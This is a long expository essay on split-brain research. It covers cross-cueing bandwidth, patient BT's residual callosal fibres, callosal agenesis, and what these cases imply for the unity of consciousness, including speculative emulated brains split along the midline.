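L.B., one of Sperry's patients, could accurately name any digit from 2 to 9 flashed on his left. Picking one of eight digits takes 3 bits, more than the single bit that Pinto's team allowed for cross-cueing. He took longer to name larger digits, and explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Volz and colleagues say it isn't clear whether tiny muscle movements carried the signal or it crossed inside his skull.

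Two rough calculations give the speed of such a channel:

- **Two options.** If one bit crossed during the delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds that Gazzaniga and Hillyard measured, the speed was 3 to 5 bits per second.
- **Eight options.** Suppose L.B. counted at five numbers a second, which is a guess. Reaching a digit would take 4.5 counts on average, or 0.9 seconds, so 3 bits would cross at about 3.3 bits per second.

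Counting passes information more slowly as the list gets longer. With 100 possible answers, it would take about 10 seconds on average to pass 6.6 bits, or 0.7 bits per second. In an early test that allowed long exposures, L.B. named six of eight things on his left, but he took about 20 seconds, and his left hemisphere may have seen them too.

A few bits per second is therefore a reasonable estimate for a practised patient with a short, familiar list of answers. Given time, that is enough to pass on which of eight digits appeared or roughly where a flash was, but far too little to pass on what a face looks like. The estimate also suggests that these experiments would work better with a large set of pictures the patient can't predict, because even a very crude cue can produce the right answer when a small set keeps repeating.

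### Three routes that look alike

Patients can get information to both hemispheres by at least three routes, and the results often look the same from the outside.

| Route | What carries the information | How an experimenter can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and sensation | One hemisphere moves part of the body, and the other sees, hears or feels the result | Restrain the head, record the eyes and muscles, and hide the hands |
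| Subcortical transfer | Fibres below the cortex, which surgeons leave in place | Use large sets of answers that the patient can't predict, because only coarse information seems to cross |
| Shared input | The same sight or sound reaches both hemispheres from outside | Give each hemisphere different input, or none |

Baynes and colleagues blocked some of the movements. J.W. bit on a bar that limited silent speech, while an eye-tracker steered mirrors to keep each picture on the same part of his retina when he moved his eyes. He still correctly named about a quarter of 100 line drawings shown on his left, compared with 96% of a smaller set on his right. He had shown no sign of this ability for about eleven years after his surgery. The researchers concluded that his right hemisphere had gained some control over speech, although cues and subcortical transfer probably helped. If the right hemisphere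 can control speech, a patient can sometimes describe something on the left without any information crossing between the hemispheres.

**Subcortical transfer.** In *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* (2000), Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga describe a patient whose right hemisphere saw a 1 or a 2. His left hemisphere could name the digit, but only when there were just two options and it knew them. He couldn't say whether two digits shown on opposite sides matched. A coarse signal had crossed, perhaps no more than "the bigger one", and he could infer the digit from it because he knew the options.

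Kingstone and Gazzaniga tested whether J.W. made his combined drawings, such as the bow and arrow, in his brain or on paper. He combined the two words much more often when he could see the paper than when they hid it. They then chose pairs whose combined meaning is different from either word, such as "break" and "fast", and he never drew the combination. He had probably combined the earlier pairs on paper.

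**Shared input.** The newest evidence comes from brain scans of the German patients. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight adults, six with complete callosotomies and two with partial ones, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. Earlier scans at rest had shown that complete callosotomy removed most of the usual functional connectivity between the hemispheres (the correlation between their activity). Some networks for movement and sensation still seemed connected, even though the patients showed disconnection in behavioural tests. When the patients watched the film, functional connectivity between the hemispheres rose across a much wider set of networks.

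A simple model shows how this could happen without any communication. Suppose activity in a region on the left is *s + a* and activity in its partner on the right is *s + b*. Here *s* is the response to the film, while *a* and *b* are unrelated fluctuations of equal size. The correlation between the regions is

r = var(*s*) / (var(*s*) + var(*a*)).

If the film accounts for half the variance in each region, the correlation between the regions (*r*) is 0.5, although no signal has passed between them. Two strangers watching the same film in different cities could show a similar correlation.

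The study is so far only a conference abstract, with no effect sizes, and it doesn't separate the patients with partial callosotomies from the rest. It also doesn't show that the film was the only cause, because the patients could have been moving their eyes or reacting in ways that both hemispheres felt. One check would be to compare a patient's left hemisphere with another viewer's right hemisphere. If those two were as closely correlated as the patient's own hemispheres, the film alone would probably be enough to explain the result.

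### One subject or two that cooperate?

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that signals through the body could, in principle, unify a split-brain patient's consciousness. The corpus callosum helps to unify experience by passing information between the hemispheres. If a tilt of the head does the same, she argued, it would be arbitrary to discount the movement because it happens outside the brain. But she thought that a patient who used the signal deliberately would be showing evidence of two centres of consciousness cooperating, whereas a movement made automatically, without the patient noticing, could be part of the mechanism of one consciousness.

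Downey argues that some patients do reach this point. He thinks they learn cross-cueing the way people learn chess or driving, slowly and with effort at first, then automatically. This would also explain why they seem unified in daily life but divided in the laboratory, where experimenters block the cues.

Most of the documented cases look more like a beginner's deliberate effort than an automatic skill. One patient, N.G., began to pause before each choice and point with her chin before her hand moved. She stopped as soon as Bogen asked her not to move her head, which suggests that the pointing was deliberate. L.B. knew that he was counting. Nobody checked whether J.W. was deliberately switching control of his hand when he combined two words in one drawing. Gazzaniga's monkeys are better evidence that cueing can be automatic, since they presumably had no idea that anything unusual had happened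 to them.

Even if cueing is automatic, Downey's argument establishes at most access unity, because he defines consciousness by access. He would need a further premise to show phenomenal unity.

Another problem is that cross-cueing carries only a few bits per second, which is enough to pass on the name of something, whereas the callosum has around 200 million fibres. Turning the head gives both hemispheres much more information, because both then see the whole scene, but each has its own copy. Two people looking at the same painting also have the same information, and we do not conclude that they are one subject. Volz and colleagues hold a view closer to this, that the right hemisphere has a separate stream of consciousness which interacts closely with the left through cueing and subcortical fibres.

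### Shared bodies and worlds in an emulation

Suppose an operator cut every direct link between the left and right halves of an emulated brain but left both connected to the same simulated body. By analogy with split-brain patients, the halves could still exchange signals. The left half could move an eye or speak, and the right half would receive the change in what the body saw or heard. The halves could also make marks on paper in a shared simulated world, or pass messages through the operator if both could send and read them. If each word were a choice among about 1,000 equally likely ones, it would carry about 10 bits. Two words per simulated second would then carry about 20 bits per second, several times more than the estimate for a patient's cues. If the emulation ran at a tenth of normal speed, a message that took the operator five seconds to pass on would arrive after half a simulated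 second.

An emulation's normal behavior would therefore not prove that its internal links were working. Correlated activity between the halves would not prove it either, because both could be responding to the same simulated scene.

Engineers could block these routes more thoroughly in an emulation than anyone can in a patient. They could give each half its own copy of the body and the world, and stop passing messages between them. To check for leaks, they could save the emulation's state and run it twice with the same random numbers, changing only whether the left half sees a spoon or a key. If every value in the right half is identical in both runs, nothing about the object has reached it. They could then restore the shared body, the shared world and the messages one at a time, and measure how much information each one carries.

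Whether a shared body could unify an emulated subject is harder to settle. Hurley's argument is stronger for emulations than for patients. If computational functionalism is right, it's hard to see why it should matter whether a signal goes through a simulated hand or a simulated nerve fibre, since either way one machine is sending numbers to another. The two routes could still differ in how much information crosses, how quickly, and what the receiving half does with it, but engineers could change all three. They could build a patch of simulated skin with 200 million points, each driven by a neuron in one half and sensed by a neuron in the other, which would in effect be a corpus callosum.

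## How few connecting fibres are enough to avoid a split?

A person can apparently lose about nine-tenths of the corpus callosum and still perform normally on the standard split-brain tests. The evidence comes from BT, one of the Bielefeld patients, who had his operation at 22. According to UC Santa Barbara, his surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. When Bekir and colleagues first tested BT, he showed none of the usual deficits. They then looked more closely at his scan and the surgeon's report and found that part of his splenium remained.

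They compared BT with three patients whose cuts were complete, NR, TJ and LJ. All four were right-handed, had speech in the left hemisphere and still had their smaller commissures. But BT had much more time to recover. The team first tested him 70 months after surgery and gave him the full set of tests at about 87 months, compared with 34 months for TJ, 26 for LJ and 6 for NR. He was also roughly 30 years younger at surgery than TJ and LJ.

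### BT's scores and the disconnection score

Each task had some trials that one hemisphere could do alone and others that required information to cross between the hemispheres. In the touch task, for example, the experimenter touched a spot on one finger of a blindfolded patient's right hand. The patient then pointed to that spot with the right thumb or, when information had to cross, to the matching spot on the left hand with the left thumb.

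In the table, the first score in each pair is for trials within one hemisphere and the second is for trials across the midline.

| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appeared on one side | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | Not tested |
| Say whether the numbers of fingers on the two sides match (all trials cross) | 9/10 | 4/10 | Not tested | 2/4 |
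| Locate a touch on the same hand or the other hand | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Name an object held out of sight | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |
| Copy a pattern with coloured blocks | 8/8, 8/8 | 8/8, 8/8 | 5/6, 0/2 | Not tested |
| Make a hand gesture on a spoken command | 6/6, 6/6 | 6/6, 5/6 | 3/3, 4/12 | 3/4, 0/3 |

The disconnection score is the proportion correct within one hemisphere minus the proportion correct across the midline. TJ's score for touch is 26/26 − 4/30, or 0.87. LJ scores 0.75, NR 0.50 and BT 0. A patient who failed everything would also score 0, so the team diagnose a disconnection only when the patient beats chance within one hemisphere and doesn't beat it across the midline.

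TJ's results show what a clear disconnection looks like. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there, and the team stopped after one trial to spare her more frustration. Yet she could accurately locate touches on that hand with its thumb. Her left hand made the correct gesture on only 4 of 12 spoken commands, but on all 9 trials when she could copy the experimenter. With the blocks, her right hand couldn't make a two-by-two square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then built most of the patterns quickly.

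Some of the evidence for BT is weaker than it looks in the table. A patient who succeeded 70% of the time would get four out of four nearly a quarter of the time, so BT could have a mild deficit despite his perfect finger counts. When he named objects with his left hand, he got only one more right than NR, but the team count BT as connected and NR as disconnected. NR's three out of five just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), in a calculation that assumes a one in five chance of guessing each object. That assumption is reasonable if NR knew which five objects to expect, but if he didn't, he would be unlikely to name three by luck.

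The block and gesture tasks can't show what BT's remaining fibres do, because NR did almost as well without them. NR's family said he had practised similar tasks, and he may have had language and spatial skills in both hemispheres before surgery. The evidence about BT's fibres therefore comes mostly from the touch task and from comparing fingers across the midline. BT got 19 out of 20 crossing trials right on these tasks, and the complete-callosotomy patients got 13 out of 55.

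### How connected the hemispheres look in a scanner

BT's scans are consistent with his test scores. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients with partial cuts kept widespread functional connectivity between the hemispheres, while those with complete cuts lost most of it. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the study compared four patients with complete cuts, two with partial cuts and 100 healthy adults. BT had about 10% of his callosum left. The other patient with a partial cut had about 62% left and also showed no disconnection.

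A conference abstract on five of these patients, Santander, Simonson and colleagues (2024), *Splitting the brain*, lists the main methods. The simplest picks one region and correlates its activity with activity everywhere else. The researchers also followed pairs of regions from moment to moment. If *z₁(t)* and *z₂(t)* are the activity of two regions at time *t*, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their product

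e(t) = z₁(t) × z₂(t)

is positive when both are above or both are below their average. The mean of *e(t)* over the scan is the ordinary correlation, but the moment-by-moment values also show when the regions rise and fall together. A third method sorts regions into groups that tend to be active together. In healthy people most of these groups span both hemispheres. After a complete cut, they were mostly confined to one side, and after a partial cut they looked nearly normal.

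These correlations can mislead. In the 2024 abstract, the patients' visual areas seemed connected across the hemispheres when their eyes were open but not when they were closed, probably another effect of shared input. But neither shared input nor the brainstem can explain BT's result, because both were also available to the patients with complete cuts. In *Structure-function dependencies in large-scale networks*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) removed the callosum from computer models based on healthy people's scans, and found that the remaining connections below the cortex weren't enough to support widespread activity across the hemispheres.

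A normal correlation between the hemispheres doesn't mean that a normal amount of information is crossing. Functional MRI mostly tracks fluctuations that take more than ten seconds each. A thin bundle of fibres might be enough to synchronise these slow fluctuations without carrying much detail, just as two offices can keep their clocks nearly matched by comparing them once a day.

*On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Roland, Snyder and colleagues, 2017), the largest study to scan patients before and after surgery, found a different pattern after partial cuts. The patients were 22 children with severe epilepsy, and the second scan was the day after surgery. Sixteen had complete cuts. The other six kept the back quarter to third of the callosum, always including the splenium, so they kept two or three times as much as BT. Their visual areas stayed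 connected across the midline, but their areas for movement and touch lost about as much connectivity as after a complete cut, whereas BT kept or regained that connectivity.

Roland and colleagues also compared each point in one hemisphere with its mirror image in the other. The average correlation fell by 1.8 standard deviations after complete cuts and by 0.8 after partial cuts. The correlation between the frontal lobes fell less after a partial cut, even though both operations cut the fibres that join them directly. The researchers suggest that signals took a longer route, back within one hemisphere, across the splenium and forward again on the other side. BT's brain may use the same route for touch.

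### Why did some earlier patients do worse?

BT isn't the first patient to keep only the back of the callosum, and several earlier ones did show deficits. Patients who kept only about a third of the splenium could share what they saw between the hemispheres but nothing else. Bekir and colleagues list three individuals who resemble BT:

- Case 9, from a 1989 study, had some disconnections when researchers tested the patient two to six months after surgery.
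- JKN also had some disconnections, probably within a year of surgery.
- DB supposedly couldn't recognise objects by touch across the midline, but the original report says she named 75% of the objects in her left hand.

Two patients described by Gordon, Bogen and Sperry in 1971, on the other hand, had no disconnection syndrome at all.

JKN may have been left with too few fibres, in a smaller piece of splenium than BT's. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold size below which the hemispheres disconnect fairly suddenly. The idea fits the evidence, but mainly because so little of the evidence tests it. Nobody has measured all these patients' remnants on one scale, and even the size of BT's is uncertain. The published paper puts it at about 1 cm, but Lukas Volz, one of its authors, gave it as less than 1 cm in his abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 symposium.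 A third of a splenium might not be much smaller than BT's remnant.

The idea that the other patients had too little time to adapt explains more. Case 9 and JKN were tested within about a year of surgery, and Roland and colleagues scanned the children after one day, whereas BT had nearly six years. His brain could have learned to send touch information through the splenium, perhaps by strengthening connections within each hemisphere that already led there. The information that crosses might then be more abstract than the sensation itself, such as "index finger, tip". A good test would be to ask him to match things that are hard to put into words, like two textures or two speeds of vibration. If he succeeds only when there is a name for what he feels, this route carries concepts rather than touch.

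But nobody tested BT in the first months after his surgery, so he may never have had a disconnection to recover from. Roland and colleagues also followed three children for two to seven years and saw no recovery in connectivity. Two of them had complete cuts, which left no splenium for the brain to learn to use. The third is a real problem for the idea, because this child had a partial cut at the age of two, when brains adapt well, and the connectivity had not returned two years later. However, the child was sedated for the second scan, which might have affected the result, and the study measured connectivity rather than behaviour. Both this child and BT are also single cases.

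Scalp recordings of electrical activity don't settle the matter. Skinner, Volz and colleagues (2026), in *Interhemispheric EEG connectivity before and after callosotomy*, measured the signal shared by pairs of electrodes. Pairs over the same hemisphere usually shared more than pairs over opposite hemispheres, even before surgery. The exception was LJ's recording 57 days after his complete cut, which showed no significant difference. The difference appeared in his later recordings, so his hemispheres may have come to share less signal over months. But all the differences were small, and he was the only patient in the sample with a complete cut.

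The surgical records may be imprecise, because surgeons don't always cut exactly what they intend to and the 1971 patients had no MRI scans to check. Those two could have done so well because they kept more of the callosum than their surgeons thought. That doesn't explain why Case 9 did badly, because that study confirmed the cut with MRI. For DB, the bigger problem is probably a loose description of the results, since DB's 75% is much closer to BT's 80% than to LJ's 20%.

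The same cut can also affect people differently. *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects on resting state subnetwork integrity* reports large differences between individuals in how much of the cortex the callosum reaches, so BT's last centimetre may have included fibres to areas that Case 9's remnant didn't reach.

Time is the best single explanation, and differences in what the remaining fibres connect probably account for some of the rest. To check, researchers would need to test and scan the same patients before a partial cut, a few weeks after it and then every year. Santander's group has scanned one patient before surgery and up to six months afterwards.

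### How much could a centimetre of callosum carry?

A rough estimate of the callosum's capacity needs three numbers:

capacity = fibres × average firing rate × bits per spike

A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends along its fibre. Suppose the corpus callosum has 200 million fibres, each carrying one spike a second on average. The fibre count is close to Tomasch's 1954 estimate of 170 to 190 million, quoted in *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex*. The firing rate is a guess, and the true average could be several times higher or lower.

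The number of bits depends on what one is measuring. If a computer has to tell another computer which fibre fired, it needs a label that picks out one fibre from 200 million. That takes log₂(200,000,000), or about 28 bits, and the whole callosum would need

200 million × 1 × 28 = 5.6 billion bits per second,

or 5.6 gigabits. With 250 million fibres it would be 7 gigabits. If BT kept a tenth of his fibres, his remnant would need about 0.56 gigabits per second.

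A brain doesn't need these labels, because each fibre already leads to a particular place. The fibre only has to convey when it fired. If timing matters to the nearest thousandth of a second, a fibre that fires once a second on average can convey at most about 11.4 bits per second. That gives a maximum of about 2.3 gigabits per second for the whole callosum and 0.23 for BT's remnant. Real fibres would carry less, since neighbours often fire together and the delay before a spike arrives varies.

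These figures illustrate the scale of the link but don't establish a minimum, since BT might have done just as well with half as many fibres. Nobody has counted his fibres or recorded how often they fire, and the estimate that he kept a tenth of them assumes that fibres are spread evenly along the callosum.

The tests need only a tiny fraction of this capacity. Picking one finger out of four takes 2 bits, so a patient who had to do it in one second would need a link that carries 2 bits per second, about a hundred-millionth of the ceiling for BT's remnant. In principle, even a very small bundle could carry that. The earlier patients who failed would still have had millions of fibres, so they probably didn't fail for lack of raw capacity. They are more likely to have lacked fibres in the right places, or time to learn to use the ones they had.

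### A thin link in an emulation

If an emulation were divided along the midline and the machines only needed to send spikes, a single 10-gigabit network cable could carry the 5.6 gigabits per simulated second in real time. More detailed models might have to send much more. A boundary inside one hemisphere would also need more bandwidth, because cortical areas on the same side have far more fibres between them.

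Suppose an operator cut this traffic to a tenth by deleting every callosal fibre except those in the last centimetre. If time explains why BT did better than earlier patients, the emulation would probably behave at first less like him than like one of the six children on the day after surgery, with vision still connected across the midline but not touch. It could recover only if its builders had modelled plasticity, the way connections between neurons change with experience. Recovery might also be slow. If the emulation ran at a tenth of normal speed, the 70 months before BT's first test would take 58 years of real time. The operator could then save the retrained emulation and start later copies from it.

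A thin network link could also work differently from a thin callosum. A nerve fibre joins two fixed places, whereas a cable can carry a message to any neuron in the model. With a tenth of the bandwidth, the software might drop nine in ten spikes at random, leaving every area with a weak connection to the other side. No surgeon has thinned a callosum evenly like this, so BT's case is little guide to it. Ageing may be the closest natural example. The healthy women of about 81 in the Danish fibre counts had about a third fewer myelinated fibres than the middle-aged men, and there's no suggestion that their brains had split. But losing a third is much less drastic than losing nine-tenths.

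Engineers could look for the minimum by removing 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of an emulation's crossing fibres, from the front or at random, starting from the same saved state each time. They could repeat the touch and naming tests immediately and after some simulated years. This would separate the effects of fibre number, location and time, which are mixed together in every patient, and find the minimum for access unity on those tests.

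The minimum for phenomenal unity could be quite different from the minimum for functional unity. Bekir and colleagues define "functional unity" as the absence of a disconnection syndrome, so BT has it because he passes the tests. Two people on the telephone could pass most of them too. One could count the fingers on the left and tell the other, who says the number aloud. One could feel a touch on the index finger and tell the other, who points to the same place on their own hand. They would have a disconnection score of zero and still be two subjects. BT is obviously a better candidate for a single subject, since he doesn't seem to be relaying messages to himself and his brain networks look almost normal. But these facts support the single-subject view only if phenomenal unity goes along with this kind of integration, which is the premise in dispute.

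The neuroscientist Christof Koch argues more confidently, in his abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium, that BT still has a single mind, as integrated information theory would suggest. The theory uses a measure called Φ for how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and holds that a conscious mind exists where a system has more Φ than any system that overlaps with it. As a surgeon cuts through the callosum, Φ for the whole cortex falls. Koch predicts that at some point severing a few more axons will take it below Φ for one of the hemispheres, and the single mind will split into two.

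BT's results are compatible with that prediction but don't test it. Koch's abstract gives no value of Φ for BT or for the patients with complete cuts, and a theory on which BT's unity faded gradually would also have predicted that he'd pass the tests. Removing an emulation's fibres a few at a time might not reveal the moment of division either, because the predicted jump is in the number of minds, and the test scores might keep falling smoothly past it.

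## Why do people born without a corpus callosum not show a split brain?

BT kept about a tenth of his corpus callosum and showed no disconnection syndrome. Most people born without a callosum, a condition called callosal agenesis, don't show the syndrome either. The condition occurs in about one in 4,000 births, according to Lynton, Suárez and Fenlon (2023) in *Brain plasticity following corpus callosum agenesis or loss*. They call the contrast with surgical patients "Sperry's paradox" because Sperry was the first to point it out.

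### How a brain grows without a callosum

The fibres of the callosum grow from neurons in the cortex of each hemisphere towards the midline. Lynton and colleagues, drawing mostly on work in mice, describe how supporting cells called glia close part of the gap between the hemispheres and release chemicals that guide the fibres across. If the gap stays open, or the glia are in the wrong place, the fibres can't cross. They turn sharply and run lengthwise inside their own hemisphere, where they form thick cords called Probst bundles. About 115 gene mutations in mice and humans can lead to these bundles. The disruption happens between the 7th and 20th weeks of pregnancy, according to *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited*.

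The callosum can be completely or partly missing, and when part of it remains, that part is usually at the front. In a related condition, hypoplasia, the whole callosum is present but unusually thin or short. "Dysgenesis" covers all of these, although researchers don't use the terms consistently.

Many people with agenesis have other brain malformations too, so it's hard to tell which of their difficulties come from the missing callosum. Siffredi, Preti and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting brain rewiring and plasticity in children born without corpus callosum*, scanned 20 Australian children with complete or partial agenesis and found further abnormalities in more than half. The children with agenesis had a median IQ of 75.5, compared with 113 in a control group, but one of them scored 126.

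### Which tests do they pass, and which do they fail?

In 1968 Saul and Sperry gave a person born without a callosum the same tests, under the same conditions, that Sperry had used on surgical patients, and found none of the usual split-brain symptoms. They tested only one person, but later researchers have mostly agreed that the full syndrome is rare in people born this way.

Researchers have also found milder problems in people born without a corpus callosum. Experiments published in 1978 and 1999 suggest that people with agenesis can compare single letters across the midline but have clear difficulty with more complex patterns. Signals also take longer to cross between their hemispheres. Conflict between the hands, a rare but striking result of damage to the callosum in adults, had not been described in people with dysgenesis before *Alien Hand, Restless Brain*.

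Other difficulties involve reasoning and social life. Brown and Paul, in *Cognitive and psychosocial deficits in agenesis of the corpus callosum*, studied two adolescents with normal intelligence, expecting problems with complex reasoning and with understanding social situations. Labadi and Beke (2017), in *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum*, found that such children had normal working memory but more trouble suppressing an automatic response. Another group attributed similar errors to slow thinking, and a third found no impairment in suppressing responses. *On the outside looking in* describes the largest survey, in which parents reported on 678 people with callosal disorders and described at least one difficulty in each.

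The survey probably overstates the harm, because people without symptoms rarely have brain scans, so few of them learn that they have the condition. Laboratory studies can understate it by recruiting only people with normal intelligence. It also isn't clear that these difficulties come from poor communication between the hemispheres, since someone might misread a joke for many reasons. Difficulty with complex patterns is better evidence of poor communication, because that task requires information from both sides.

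### What could replace the callosum?

Probst bundles are the most obvious candidate explanation, because they contain the fibres that would have formed the callosum. All 13 of Siffredi's children with complete agenesis had them. But the bundles stay within one hemisphere, so they can't carry signals directly to the other. A few of their fibres may cross further down, through the hippocampal commissure. The bundles may also help distant areas of the same hemisphere work together. Lynton and colleagues think the bundles probably do something, since the developing brain usually eliminates misdirected fibres but keeps these for life. Nobody has shown what they do.

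The anterior commissure might compensate for the missing callosum, since it also crosses the midline and seems to be enlarged in some people with agenesis. Even one twice the usual size would have less than 4% as many fibres as a callosum, though that might be enough to pass split-brain tests. The bigger problem is that most callosotomy patients also keep their anterior commissure and still show the split-brain syndrome. So to compensate in people with agenesis, it would have to connect different areas.

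There's some evidence that the anterior commissure can connect the visual areas of the two hemispheres in people born without a callosum. Van Meer, Houtman and colleagues (2016), in *Interhemispheric Connections between the Primary Visual Cortical Areas via the Anterior Commissure*, scanned a 53-year-old man with complete agenesis who could combine the images from his two eyes normally. They traced fibres through his anterior commissure that joined the first visual areas of the two hemispheres. In nine people with a callosum, the fibres joining these areas crossed only through the callosum.

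The best-known proposal came from Fernanda Tovar-Moll and colleagues in 2014. They described two abnormal tracts joining the parietal lobes, areas that help people recognise objects by touch. One runs through the lower front of the brain and crosses in the anterior commissure. The other crosses in the midbrain, through the posterior commissure. They suggested that these tracts explain why people with agenesis can still pass complex touch information between the hemispheres. Siffredi's team looked for the same tracts in a larger group.

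| Tract | Tovar-Moll's team: 6 people with dysgenesis, aged 2 to 33 | Siffredi and colleagues: 20 children with agenesis | Siffredi and colleagues: 29 children with a normal callosum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the anterior commissure | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Through the posterior commissure | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Four of the 20 children in Siffredi's study had both tracts and 12 had neither, even though the study counted a tract as present if the software traced even a single line along it. The parietal lobes of children with the tracts were no more closely correlated than those of children without them. The software can trace tracts that don't exist, which might explain why two of the healthy children seemed to have one.

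These results make it unlikely that the two tracts are the general explanation. They don't rule out a role for the tracts, because Siffredi's team measured brain activity and IQ but didn't report whether each child could match objects between the hands. If the 12 children without the tracts could do this as well as the others, the case for the tracts would be very weak.

Other explanations don't need a replacement route between the hemispheres. *Cortical lateralization of cheirosensory processing in callosal dysgenesis* (Monteiro, de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues, 2019) lists language in both hemispheres as one of the main hypotheses. Another is that touch from each hand reaches both hemispheres directly from the thalamus. With either arrangement, a person could name a spoon in the left hand without any information crossing between the hemispheres.

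Language in both hemispheres can't be the whole answer. It would help a person name a spoon but not judge whether two letters on opposite sides match. *Effect of corpus callosum agenesis on the language network* notes that healthy adults whose language is more evenly divided between the hemispheres tend to have a larger rear callosum, so there's no obvious reason to expect language in both hemispheres in people with no callosum. Touch signals reaching both hemispheres are a more promising explanation for tasks done with the hands, but they wouldn't help with visual tasks.

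The most likely answer is that people with agenesis rely on different combinations of these mechanisms, which would explain why no single tract is found in all of them.

### Do the hemispheres still work in step?

The strongest evidence that activity in the two hemispheres stays correlated without a corpus callosum comes from Tyszka, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* (2011). They scanned eight adults with complete agenesis and eight controls of similar age and IQ while they lay awake with their eyes closed. They divided each hemisphere into 48 regions and correlated each region's activity with that of its partner on the other side. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no region where this correlation differed significantly between the groups. They also identified 20 networks in the agenesis group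 and found counterparts for 19 of them in the controls.

With eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed real differences. A difference of one standard deviation wouldn't have been significant even before the correction. Three pairs of regions near the midline at the back of the brain were less correlated in the agenesis group, by more than 1.2 standard deviations each, but these differences didn't survive the correction. The result is still very different from what happens after surgery. Tyszka's team found all ten standard networks in the agenesis group, while *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* found all ten in only one of seven callosotomy patients, a patient whose surgeons had cut the back of the callosum.

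One proposal is that signals from the thalamus or midbrain might drive both hemispheres at once, as seems to happen in songbirds, which have no callosum. But surgical patients keep both structures and still lose most of the correlation between their hemispheres' activity after a complete cut. If shared signals explain the correlation in people born without a callosum, those signals must be stronger in them, or their cortex must respond differently.

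Other studies found abnormalities in faster activity or in timing:

- *The Role of Corpus Callosum Development in Functional Connectivity and Cognitive Processing* reports weaker coupling both within and between hemispheres in rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles a second. People with weaker coupling in certain regions also did worse on tests of verbal speed and executive function (planning and self-control).
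- *Dynamic Interhemispheric Desynchronization in Marmosets and Humans* reports normal correlations in ten people, four with agenesis and six with hypoplasia. But in the hypoplasia group, slow waves of activity in the sensory areas of the two hemispheres were 1.6 seconds out of step.
- *Increased cognitive complexity reveals abnormal brain network activity* reports abnormalities that emerged as a task became harder.

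Most of these results are compatible with Tyszka's, because slow fluctuations at rest can look normal even when quick exchanges during a difficult task are impaired. The behavioural tests suggest roughly the same pattern.

### Growing without a link and losing one

*Paradoxically greater interhemispheric transfer deficits in partial than complete callosal agenesis* (1998) summarises two reasons Sperry gave for why cutting the callosum does more damage than being born without one. Surgeons usually operate after the brain has lost much of its early ability to reorganise. Removing a structure the brain already uses is also more disruptive than never having had it. Someone born without a callosum, for example, never relied on it to carry touch information from the left hand to the speech areas.

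Age at surgery should separate these reasons, because a young child who has the operation loses a working callosum but still has a very adaptable brain. Lynton and colleagues report that children who have the operation before puberty keep some connectivity between the hemispheres. Yet the three children whom Roland's team followed for years after surgery didn't regain the connectivity they had lost. Adaptability in childhood may therefore matter less than development before birth, when the long fibres are still growing toward their targets.

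Researchers have also deleted the callosal connections from wiring maps of healthy brains, but this "virtual callosotomy" did not reproduce agenesis. The brains of people born without a callosum varied more from one another than the edited maps did.

Having part of a callosum doesn't always help. The 1998 study found worse transfer between the hemispheres in partial agenesis than in complete agenesis. In *Corpus callosum dysgenesis causes novel patterns of structural and functional brain connectivity* (2021), Szczupak, Ferraz and colleagues compared 11 patients with 45 healthy people. The patients with no callosum had few fibres crossing the midline, but their functional connections joined the same regions as in healthy people. The patients with a small callosum had about as many functional connections as usual, but many joined the wrong regions. The patient groups were tiny, and the researchers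 counted every correlation above 0.1 as a connection, however weak or strong. Still, both studies suggest that a poor link might leave a developing brain worse off than no link, perhaps because the brain keeps relying on the link and never builds a substitute.

### Does unity need any particular tract?

The evidence supports the claim that a callosum isn't necessary for *access* unity on the standard tests, at least if the brain developed without one. It doesn't show that any adequate route between the hemispheres is enough for a unified mind, whichever tracts it uses. All eight of Tyszka's participants still had their anterior and posterior commissures. To show that these aren't necessary either, researchers would need to test people born without all three tracts.

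"Adequate" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the tests. If a route counts as adequate whenever the person passes, the principle is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. A useful version would specify how much information has to cross, how quickly, and between which areas. People with agenesis have trouble with complex patterns, which suggests that their routes are adequate for letters but not for everything a callosum carries.

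Explanations that don't require a route between the hemispheres are a more serious problem. If each hemisphere could speak and feel both hands, passing the naming and touch tests would be no evidence of whether there was one subject or two. Comparisons across the midline are more informative, but only if each half of the picture reaches just one hemisphere. People with agenesis are probably single subjects, since they can make simple comparisons of this kind and their hemispheres are closely coordinated. But this inference again depends on access unity being a sign of phenomenal unity.

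### Emulations of brains with and without a callosum

If the biological cases are a guide, cutting the midline links in an emulation of an ordinary adult would make it resemble a patient just after callosotomy, not a person with agenesis. Running it for many simulated years might not help much, because most of the proposed substitutes for the callosum are long fibres that took unusual paths before birth, and a model that only strengthens or weakens existing connections can't grow new ones.

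Builders could instead grow a simulated brain from an embryonic stage with a thin link between its halves. It might compensate for the limited connection as it developed, which the brains of people with agenesis seem to do. But this would create a new individual, so it wouldn't help an operator who wanted to run an existing person on poorly connected machines. A thin link might also be worse than none, if the results on partial agenesis and hypoplasia apply to simulated brains.

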